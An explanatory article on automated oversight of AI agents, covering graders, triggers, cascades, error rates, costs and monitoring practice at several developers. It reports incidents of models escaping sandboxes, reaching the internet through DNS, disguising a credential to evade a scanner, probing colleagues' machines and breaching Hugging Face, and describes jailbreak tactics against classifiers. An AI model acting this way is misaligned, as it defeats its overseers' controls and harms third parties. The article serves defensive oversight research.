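# Automated oversight of AI: when to call a grader, and who checks the grader

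## What an automated overseer is made of

Automated oversight is the use of AI models, often alongside simpler programs, to check the outputs and actions of other AI models. It is appealing because AI systems now produce far more than people can read. A coding agent, for example, is a language model that writes software, runs commands on a computer, looks at the results and continues, sometimes for hours. It can issue thousands of commands a day. Most are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder or running a test, but a few could delete a production database or copy a password to a public website.

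The older arrangement is to have the user approve each risky command by hand, which works badly when there are many commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts. People who click "approve" all day tend to stop reading. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar fatigue among users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It also reports that some users avoid the prompts by switching the restrictions off, and that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command that begins with "python".

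### The parts

An automated overseer takes the user's place at the prompt. The *overseen system* is the AI model or agent being checked, here the coding agent. The *grader* reads an output and returns a verdict or a score. It is usually another language model, but it can be a conventional program or a person. Papers also call it a judge, monitor, reviewer or evaluator. The *trigger* selects which outputs go to the grader, and is either a rule or a model that takes little compute to run.

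In Codex, the trigger for calling the grader is a fixed boundary. The agent works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit within one part of the disk and run local commands, but cannot use the network. To do anything else, it must ask to leave the sandbox. Each request goes to the grader, a separate agent that considers the user's intent, the security policy and the command's likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the proportions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not graded. The grader approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The proportions depend on how tightly the operator restricts the sandbox. This trigger greatly reduces the amount of grading, but no grader checks a harmful command that runs inside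 the sandbox.

Many graders return a score rather than a yes or no, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging an action. A lower threshold catches more bad actions but also stops more good ones, so the same grader can have many error rates.

### What happens to the verdict

The operator can use a verdict to block the action. The grader then has to finish before the command runs, which adds delay and expense to every action it checks. A wrong denial interrupts the work, although the disruption can be small. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, the denial comes with a reason and Codex goes on to find an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

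A verdict can also serve as a reward or penalty in training. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure samples outputs from a model, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If a grader supplies the scores, the model learns from the grader's mistakes as well as its sound judgements. A consistent error in the reward can change the model's behaviour on every later task, while a wrong block affects only one command. Verdicts can train graders too. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), describes a method in which one model answers questions, grades its own answers and then compares the gradings. The better and worse gradings become training pairs for the grader.

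The remaining use is to record the verdict for review. Nothing waits for the grader, so it can be slow and thorough, but the action has already happened by the time it gives a verdict. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a Spanish-language news comparison of three developers, reports that Anthropic reviews transcripts of its internal use in this way. A separate Anthropic monitor searches training data for reward hacking, meaning tricks that earn reward without doing the task, and the company says it does not train its models against that monitor. Verdicts on a training run therefore need not enter the reward. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar practice, in which staff track flags for misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning and use them to guide investigations and decisions about the run.

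Review after the fact can still be quick enough to limit damage. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access. It used DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. The monitors caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, according to the company's own account as reported in Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

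### Error rates when bad actions are rare

A grader can fail in two ways. Its *miss rate* (or false-negative rate) is the share of bad outputs that it lets through, and its *recall* is one minus the miss rate. Its *false-alarm rate* (or false-positive rate) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. To judge how far to trust a flag, an operator needs both rates and the *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are bad.

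Suppose a fleet of coding agents takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, a base rate of 0.01%. A grader with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate checks every action.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The grader raises 10,089 flags and 90 of them are real, fewer than one in a hundred. This share of real cases among the flags is the grader's *precision*. With base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, it comes to:

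precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

When b is tiny, false alarms make up most of the denominator. A grader that missed nothing would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. To make half of the flags real, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because this grader is right on 99.0% of actions, while a program that approved everything would be right on 99.99%.

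The base rate in the example is invented, but alerts in real use can be about as scarce. Over five months, OpenAI ran a monitor on tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of individual agent runs). IT Brief UK reported that about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and that no real conversation reached the highest severity. That is fewer than one alert per ten thousand trajectories, though the true base rate also includes whatever the monitor missed.

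A precision below 1% can be tolerable, depending on what happens after a flag. If a correct flag brings a benefit G and a false one does harm C, flagging does more good than harm on average only when the precision exceeds C / (G + C). In the example, the benefit of catching a bad action must be at least 111 times the harm of a false alarm. That is easy to satisfy when the bad action would destroy a database and a false alarm causes one retry. It is much harder when an engineer spends ten minutes on every flag, since 10,089 flags would then take about 1,700 hours.

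*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) measured such a break-even point in a different setting. Its experiments inserted warning tags into partly finished derivations, some correct and some containing an error, and compared how many answers the tags corrected with how many they made wrong. In one set-up, a monitor could be wrong on more than 70% of its flags and still improve the results. Llama-3.1-8B was more easily misled by false warnings and needed a monitor that was right on 56% to 59% of its flags.

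False alarms also lead people to stop using the tool, an effect the formula leaves out. In a post on its automated code reviewer, OpenAI argues that users bypass a defence that raises too many false alarms, and says it accepted somewhat lower recall for that reason. Accepting more false alarms in return for higher recall makes sense for a first check that takes little compute and sends its flags to a better grader rather than a person.

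### When to call the grader, and what checks it

The first design question is which outputs the grader should read. It can read all of them, only those that set off a trigger, or a random sample. Reading everything means running the grader on every output. A trigger avoids most of those runs, but bad outputs can then be missed by either the trigger or the grader. A random sample also needs few runs and doesn't depend on anyone guessing what looks suspicious, but it leaves most bad actions unread. A 5% sample of the million actions above would contain about five of the hundred bad ones.

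Developers mix these answers. For much of its internal traffic, OpenAI triggers the grader with activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the grader also receives a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag, and internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes directly to the grader. Anthropic reviews some of its traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, according to Diario TI.

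In practice, an earlier version of OpenAI's system may not have reviewed "everything". The research organisations METR and Redwood Research tested that version in July and August 2026. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic meant for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

The second design question is what checks the grader, since it also makes mistakes. The worked example assumed a miss rate of 10%, but an operator cannot assume one. A person who reads all 10,089 flags learns how many are false but learns nothing about the ten bad actions that the grader passed, which are among the 989,911 unflagged ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions would have about a 1% chance of containing even one of them.

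*Meta-evaluation* means measuring how good a grader is. For rare failures, it usually requires cases with known answers. Trębacz and colleagues tested their grader on synthetic dangerous actions because ordinary traffic at OpenAI contained too few real ones.

The cheap alternative is to have another model check the grader's verdicts. Silva and colleagues call this second model a meta-judge, or "judge of judges". They note that graders can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or answers from models like themselves, and that researchers have rarely scrutinised the verdicts beyond comparing them with human labels. But a meta-judge is also a language model and may have the same biases. When two checks go wrong on the same cases, they have *shared errors*, and the second does not correct the first. Adding a third model to check the second leaves the same problem. The chain of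 checks has to end in an *anchor*, which can be a person, a known answer or a mechanical test.

### Three things called "layers"

Much confusion about how many checks a system needs comes from the word "layer", which covers three different arrangements.

*Stages* are successive checks on the same output. A series of them, in which each settles the easy cases and passes on the rest, is a *cascade*. The "Layer 0" to "Layer 3" of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) are stages: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, an investigating agent that reconstructs the case, and an automated investigation that can compare the transcript with network records. (Anthropic uses "layers" a little differently, for a check on what its coding agent reads and another on what it does.)

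*Levels* are checks on checkers. The grader is level one, and whatever grades the grader is level two. Unlike a stage, which checks whether an action was bad, a level checks whether a verdict was right. The same model can do both jobs. OpenAI's reviewer is the next stage of a cascade when it reads an action that the probes flagged. When it reads the random 5% sample of actions that the probes passed, it also tests the probes. According to Diario TI, OpenAI takes this sample because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

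*Capability steps* are links in a chain of increasingly strong models. A weaker model that people trust oversees a stronger one, which, if that goes well, becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement and calls it nested scalable oversight. The abstract uses the term "oversight levels", though no model in the chain grades a grader's verdicts.

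The answer to "how many?" differs in each case. For stages, it depends mostly on cost. A second stage in the worked example would read 10,089 actions instead of a million, so it could cost about a hundred times as much per action as the first stage for the same total. It can clear false alarms, but it may also release a bad action that the first stage caught, and it cannot recover one that the first stage missed. Another stage is worth adding as long as the savings outweigh those extra misses.

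The levels of checking above the grader don't need to run on all the traffic, because they only check the grader. A few hundred well-chosen cases now and then may be enough. The number of levels needed depends on how soon the chain reaches an anchor and on whether each new checker makes different mistakes from the one below. One level of careful human checking can be more useful than several levels of models that miss the same errors.

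Oversight through capability steps works only if every step succeeds. Engels and colleagues treat each step as a contest between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it, and multiply the overseer's chances of winning each contest to get the chance that all the steps succeed. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. Smaller steps narrow the gap between the overseer and its opponent, which raises the chance of success at each step but requires more steps. In their calculations, the best number of steps rises with the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and appears to fall to one where the contest favours the model under oversight. The multiplication assumes the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues caution that in practice a failure at one step could make failure at the next more or less likely.

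## The case for grading every output

The simplest policy is to run the grader on everything the overseen system produces, so that no bad output goes ungraded because a trigger missed it. If a trigger selects 90% of bad outputs for grading and the grader flags 90% of those, together they catch 81%, while running the grader on every output would catch about 90%. The gap is smaller when the trigger and the grader tend to miss the same outputs, because the grader would then catch fewer of the ones the trigger skipped.

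Some misbehaviour only shows up over a series of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from internal use of a model that can work on one problem for days. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from the server behind an evaluation. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an access credential, so the model disguised the credential to evade the scanner. Each step could look acceptable alone, so a trigger that examines one action at a time may never fire.

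OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session. The company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be low-severity. One was an attempt to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. The post gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate. The case supports reading all the steps together, since a grader that judged each step separately could have missed the pattern too.

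With a score for every output, the operator can also compare this month's model with last month's, or rank a day's outputs and send the worst 200 to reviewers. If the operator grades only the outputs that a trigger flags, the average score may change just because the trigger flags different outputs.

The comparison is sound only while the grader, its instructions and its scale stay the same. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) found little consistency in research on SummEval, a benchmark for text summaries. The human annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. Later papers asked model graders to score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales with a maximum of 3, 5, 10 or 100. One paper didn't define fluency.

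Reinforcement learning nearly requires a score for every attempt. A common procedure compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same task, so it cannot use an attempt without a score. The developer can discard unscored attempts, which wastes computation, or give them a default score, which rewards bad attempts that the trigger misses. The score need not come from a model, however. A program can score every attempt by running tests on code or comparing answers with a key, while a separate misconduct grader checks only some attempts.

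### How a model grader reaches a verdict

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information to determine the cost.

To grade that answer, the operator first writes a *rubric*, which sets out what counts as a fault, such as a statement that contradicts the source. The operator then chooses the context, which includes the answer and whatever the grader needs to check it. That could be the question and the three passages. To check a coding agent, the grader might need the user's instructions, the security policy and the agent's earlier actions. Some graders also receive a reference answer, or two outputs to compare.

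A program sends the grader the rubric and context in one prompt. The grader returns a verdict in a fixed form, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a list of faults. Chehbouni and colleagues note that it can also return an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The program then applies the operator's threshold, for example by flagging every answer that scores below 3.

The same model can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so some operators call it several times. Suppose one call has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that three calls make independent errors. If the operator flags an output whenever any call does, recall rises to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 14%. If at least two calls must flag it, recall is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 0.7%. Real calls to one model share errors, so repeating them helps less.

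In the second-floor case, Kumar and colleagues ran the grader three times on the answer alone, and it never found a fault. When they added the passages, it flagged the answer and cited the first passage, which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The earlier prompt had lacked that evidence, so changing the threshold would not have supplied it.

### What the grader needs to read

Kumar and colleagues tested this on seven public datasets. They ran the same grader with the same instructions, once without the source material and once with it. On some datasets, both runs also included the user's question. Much of their scoring uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the grader's recall and the share of acceptable items it does not flag. A grader that flags everything scores 0.5, as does one that guesses at random.

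| Material graded | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims, LLM-AggreFact (three graders) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| News summaries, FRANK | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Answers to questions, HaluEval | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Dialogue, HaluEval | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents, HaluEval | 0.689 | 0.700 |

In the LLM-AggreFact test, Kumar and colleagues tried three graders (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Supplying the document made far more difference than paying for a stronger grader, even though the most expensive grader costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest. The best result without the document was 0.587, and the worst with it was 0.775.

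A balanced accuracy near 0.5 can mean the grader misses bad outputs or that it flags good ones. On the news summaries, when the grader did not have the article, it flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. Giving it the article cut that false-alarm rate to 31%, with a small loss of recall. On RAGTruth, the collection that includes the second-floor answer, Kumar and colleagues tried to improve the grader without giving it the source, by adding a program that checks the answer for internal contradictions. False alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but recall fell from 65% to 30%. An operator who grades everything without the source may have to choose between flagging most of the good material and missing most of the defects.

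Extra material can make the grader worse. Adding an unrelated document of similar length raised false alarms on RAGTruth from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On the news summaries, adding a correct, human-written summary beside the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. Kumar and colleagues think the grader marked sentences as wrong when the reference summary did not cover them. But a reference helped on the HaluEval questions, which each have a single correct answer.

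These results have several limits. The datasets mostly test whether text agrees with a source or an instruction, which differs from judging an agent's commands. Giving the grader the source made little difference on dialogue and long documents, and it reduced detection of errors in translations out of English. The authors work at a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions in its private repository, where outsiders cannot yet check them. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the standard set in advance. Some of the RAGTruth and FRANK figures rely on a model to match the grader's complaints to the marked errors, and no person audited the matches. The LLM-AggreFact result avoids that problem because it compares verdicts directly with human labels.

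### OpenAI's coverage before and after July 2026

Even a grader with the right inputs must be run on the right traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped their sandbox, found exposed login credentials online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes the attack to the agents' attempts to find solutions to the test.

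OpenAI already had a grader, auto-review, that checks requests to leave the sandbox in Codex, but did not use it in these tests. The company later ran auto-review on records of the incident. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

OpenAI had also been monitoring *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The incident report says this monitoring focused particularly on internal coding rather than research workloads. In an update on 18 August 2026, OpenAI instead said the main focus was internal deployments and major reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. The two accounts differ on training runs, but neither names capability tests like these as a priority. Choosing workloads to monitor by their expected risk works like a trigger, and this one left out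 the workload where the attack began.

The company now says it aims to monitor chain of thought on all workloads where a model is connected to tools. By the August report, it had extended monitoring to reinforcement-learning training and to evaluations of its most capable models, alongside internal coding. The monitors check the model's available reasoning and its actions for signs of misbehavior such as deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security controls.

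OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this judgement after it knew what had happened. Redwood Research, one of the two outside organisations that investigated the incident, says confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its work.

### Cost

The usual objection to full coverage is that it costs too much. The cost depends on how many times the operator calls the grader, how much text it reads and writes, and the price of each token, the small unit of text by which developers charge:

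grading cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The cost of grading is best compared with the cost of the work being graded. Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 reads 4,000 tokens of source material and writes a 1,000-token answer. At the list prices Kumar and colleagues give, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the answer costs 4.5 cents, or $45,000 for a million answers. Suppose the grader is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. If it reads a 500-token rubric and the answer, then writes a 200-token verdict, grading a million answers costs $950, or $2,150 if it also reads the source.

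| Grader | Context | Cost of grading a million answers | Share of the cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answer only | $950 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answer and source | $2,150 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Answer only | $12,500 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Answer and source | $32,500 | 72% |

Calling the grader three times would triple each figure. In this example, the cheaper grader with the source costs about a sixth as much as the expensive one without it, and the LLM-AggreFact results suggest it would also be much more accurate.

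An operator can sometimes send the grader less of the source. On RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The grader retained 98% of its recall, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. They also built a grader from a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another. It matched the language-model grader's recall on RAGTruth with a quarter fewer false alarms, but did little better than chance on summaries that paraphrase their source.

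Long agent runs cost more to monitor because the grader may need to reread the history. If an agent runs for 200 steps and adds 500 tokens at each, reading the run once at the end takes 100,000 tokens, or 3 cents of input for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rereading everything after each step takes about 10 million tokens, or $3, while rereading every 20 steps costs 17 cents in total. The agent also rereads its own history, which at Opus prices would cost about $50 before any discount for repeated text. Grading after every step would therefore add only about 6% to the agent's input bill.

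Discounts, graders that reason at length and several calls per step can all change that share. At a large developer, the total can still be substantial. OpenAI says it is investing significantly more computing power in chain-of-thought monitoring. The newsletter thezvi quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company has shifted "a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems and alignment research. Neither statement gives a figure to compare with the cost of the work.

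Extending coverage can also delay other work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it expanded monitoring and strengthened its research environments. The pause had several purposes, so monitoring accounts for only part of the delay.

### Delay

If every action has to wait for a verdict, a grader that takes two seconds adds nearly seven minutes to a 200-step run. The operator can reduce this delay by making the agent wait only before actions that would be hard to undo, and grading ordinary actions while the agent continues. The agent may then do damage with an ordinary action before the verdict arrives.

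OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, according to its incident report. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if the responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In that hour, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions. This response would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, but it could have been fast enough to stop the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents reached the internet on 8 July and the compromise began on 11 July. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

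### False alarms

False alarms are the more serious difficulty because they grow with traffic. With the source supplied, the false-alarm rate in the LLM-AggreFact test was 15%. At that rate, a million acceptable outputs would produce 150,000 false flags. Ordinary traffic should contain fewer difficult cases than a benchmark, however. OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding produced few alerts, which shows that full coverage need not produce so many.

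Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection because detecting misbehaviour in one trajectory is different from raising useful alerts across millions. Events before the attack give that objection some weight. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a conventional security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking tests and found that agents were using a software store to exchange messages, but they did not recognise how serious this was, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

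The new rule on pausing activity responds to that kind of mistake, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive, since an alert that staff cannot resolve may stop a large experiment. Defenders of full coverage can reply that the operator need not send every flag to a person. If every output has a score, reviewers can start with the highest-scoring cases and read as many as they have time for. Better instructions can also reduce false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues required the grader to cite a numbered source sentence for each fault, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by only half a percentage point.

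Another way to spare reviewers is to return the verdict to the overseen system and have it revise the output. Kumar and colleagues tested this on tasks whose requirements a program could check. Before revision, the answers met 84% of the requirements. After one round of feedback from a grader that had seen only the answers, they met 70%. Answers from a system that was simply told to revise met 87%. The grader's feedback led the system to fix 90 failures but break 331 requirements it had already met. The grader had wrongly flagged more than half of those 331.

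That grader was unusually handicapped because it had seen neither the user's request nor the requirements. In a smaller test where it saw the request but not the requirements, the share of requirements met still fell by eight percentage points. When it saw the full instructions, the share reached 88%, about the same as when the model was asked to revise without any other feedback. Kumar and colleagues also tried passing on only the most serious complaint about each answer from the grader that had seen neither the request nor the requirements. This reduced the damage by about 60%, but the answers were still worse than before revision.

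## The case for deciding first whether to call the grader

When a grader checks every action, most of its verdicts change nothing. If 100 of a million actions are bad, the other 999,900 calls to the grader can at best confirm that an action was fine. The case for a trigger, which decides whether to call the grader, is that the operator can use little compute to identify most of those harmless actions, skip grading them, and use the compute saved to examine the rest more carefully.

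The value of a call depends on the chance that the output is bad. Call that chance p, the grader's recall r, and the benefit of stopping a bad action G. Leaving aside the harm of false alarms, a call is worth making when:

p × r × G > price of the call

Suppose the grader has a recall of 90% and costs 0.2 cents a call, roughly the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the earlier cost example. If stopping a bad action saves $100, a call on an average action is worth 0.9 cents, so grading every action saves money. If a trigger selects 95 of the 100 bad actions and 5% of the acceptable ones, about 1 in 530 selected actions is bad, and a call on a selected action is worth 17 cents. Only 5 of the 949,910 unselected actions are bad, so a call on an unselected action is worth about 0.05 cents, a quarter of its price.

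This conclusion depends on how much harm a bad action does. If stopping one saved $10,000, grading an action the trigger didn't select would be worth about 5 cents, and the operator should grade everything. A trigger makes most sense when the grader is expensive, such as a person or a slow investigating agent, or when a missed case does limited harm.

### What can fire a trigger

A fixed rule triggers on something visible in the output, such as a forbidden command or an unknown web address. It takes almost no compute and anyone can inspect it, but it responds to the form of an action rather than its purpose. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 text patterns on coding agents and found that the patterns often matched harmless code.

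A lightweight classifier trained on labelled examples can look for harm directly or for a topic in which harm is possible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system whose first tier only decides whether a conversation is about biology. A topic is easier to recognise than a bad intention, but this trigger also sends every biology student's question to the more compute-intensive check. Activation probes are the classifiers that need the least extra compute, because they reuse numbers the overseen model already computes, but they require access to the model's internals.

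A grader's uncertainty can also determine when to call a stronger one. A cheap grader reads every output, decides the cases where it is confident, and sends the rest to a stronger grader. This selects cases the cheap grader is unsure about rather than cases that look suspicious, so it fails when the cheap grader is confident and wrong.

Finally, the agent can request a check, as when Codex asks to leave its sandbox. This needs no detector, but something outside the agent must stop it from acting without asking. Otherwise the operator relies on the agent to recognise its own dangerous actions and report them.

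### The arithmetic of two stages

Running checks in series is an older idea than language models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trace the design to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on finding objects in images. Their first layer used little computation to reject the vast majority of negative examples, which left the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones.

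Suppose a system flags an output only if both the trigger and the grader flag it. The trigger has recall r1, false-alarm rate f1 and cost c1 per output. The grader has recall r2, false-alarm rate f2 and cost c2, with both rates measured on the outputs that the trigger sends to it. A share r1 of the bad outputs reaches the grader, which flags a share r2 of those. The same reasoning applies to the acceptable outputs, so:

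overall recall = r1 × r2

overall false-alarm rate = f1 × f2

cost per output = c1 + e × c2

The escalated share e is the fraction of all traffic that the trigger sends to the grader. If b is the base rate of bad outputs, e equals b × r1 + (1 − b) × f1. When bad outputs are rare, e is close to f1, the trigger's false-alarm rate, so most calls to the grader come from false alarms.

The operator could instead flag an output if either stage flags it. The miss rates then multiply, and the false alarms nearly add up:

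overall recall = 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)

overall false-alarm rate = f1 + (1 − f1) × f2

cost per output = c1 + (1 − e) × c2

In these formulas, r2 and f2 describe the grader's performance on the outputs the trigger did not flag, because those are the ones it now reads. The table applies both rules to the million actions, using the trigger above at 1% of the grader's cost. It assumes that the two stages make independent errors and that the grader has a 1% false-alarm rate.

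| Rule | Recall | False flags per million actions | Cost (grading everything = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 90% | 9,999 | 1.00 |
| Flag if both flag | 85.5% | 500 | 0.06 |
| Flag if either flags | 99.5% | 59,494 | 0.96 |

Requiring both flags lowers recall by 4.5 points but removes 95% of the false alarms and 94% of the cost. Accepting either flag catches almost everything but saves very little, because the grader still has to read nearly all the traffic.

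When the trigger and the grader share errors, the both-flag rule performs closer to the grader alone, but the either-flag rule becomes less effective. If the grader also misses the five bad actions that the trigger misses, the either-flag rule's recall is 95% instead of 99.5%.

When both stages must flag a case, overall recall cannot exceed the trigger's recall, r1, however good the grader is. Because the grader cannot recover a case the trigger misses, and a false alarm adds only one grader call, the operator should set the trigger to catch as much as possible and leave the grader to filter out false alarms. If a looser setting raised r1 from 95% to 99% and the trigger's false alarm rate, f1, from 5% to 15%, overall recall would rise from 85.5% to 89.1% and cost from 0.06 to 0.16.

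The savings can also pay for a better grader. At the original setting, the budget for grading everything would cover a grader that costs nearly 20 times as much per call. If the new grader caught 97% of the bad actions it read, the cascade would catch 92%, more than the old grader catches by reading everything. The cascade catches more only if r1 is greater than the old grader's recall divided by the new one's. If the trigger selected 90% of the bad actions, the cascade would catch fewer than the old grader unless the new one were perfect.

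### A probe in front of a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues built such a cascade at Anthropic to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They focused on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's earlier system read the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless-looking code, or by having the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". An *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer alongside the prompt, was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run.

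Cunningham and colleagues first put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. It used about a third as much compute per exchange and escalated about 10% of the traffic. Together, the two classifiers use 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43, of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so once a trigger is selective, further savings have to come mainly from reducing the compute the trigger itself uses.

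The production system therefore uses a linear probe as its trigger. At each token of the conversation, the probe multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds the results to produce a harm score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe was hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must score the answer as it is being written. A harmful exchange can open harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score the opening as harmful too. The researchers gave more weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not trigger it. Removing either measure let more attacks through.

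When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two raw scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than a second classifier's scores were, so averaging in the probe corrects more errors than averaging in a second classifier would. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the combination stopped more attacks than either the probe or the classifier alone.

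Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were therefore flagged for refusal, so the probe could have a low threshold for escalation without causing many refusals.

| System | Compute (earlier system = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found by testers |
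|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then main classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe system uses about 40 times less compute than running the exchange classifier on everything. Routing accounts for only part of this reduction, because a newer version of the main classifier had already cut compute threefold by itself. The probe system's refusal rate is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system of this kind, although both systems in the middle of the table refused slightly less often.

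The evidence on security is weaker. No tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions in about 1,700 hours of attempts, but the probe system leads the exchange classifier only because it had one known serious vulnerability and the classifier had two. We also can't calculate a miss rate from the shadow deployment, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the probe let through.

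### Letting the trigger settle clear cases

A trigger can settle cases in both directions. It accepts an output whose score is below a lower threshold, flags one above an upper threshold, and calls the grader only for scores in between. Write u for the share that the trigger flags outright and v for the share it escalates, measured separately for bad and acceptable outputs:

overall recall = u(bad) + v(bad) × r2

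overall false-alarm rate = u(acceptable) + v(acceptable) × f2

In this design, the grader can no longer clear the trigger's most confident false alarms, so the trigger must be reliable at both very low and very high scores.

Kramár and colleagues tested such a cascade at Google DeepMind on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model processes the prompt, and uncertain cases go to a second language model prompted to classify them. When Flash was also the grader and was called for about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its inference cost. If every call cost the same, calling Flash for 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as calling it for all of them, so the larger saving must come from fewer calls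 or shorter prompts.

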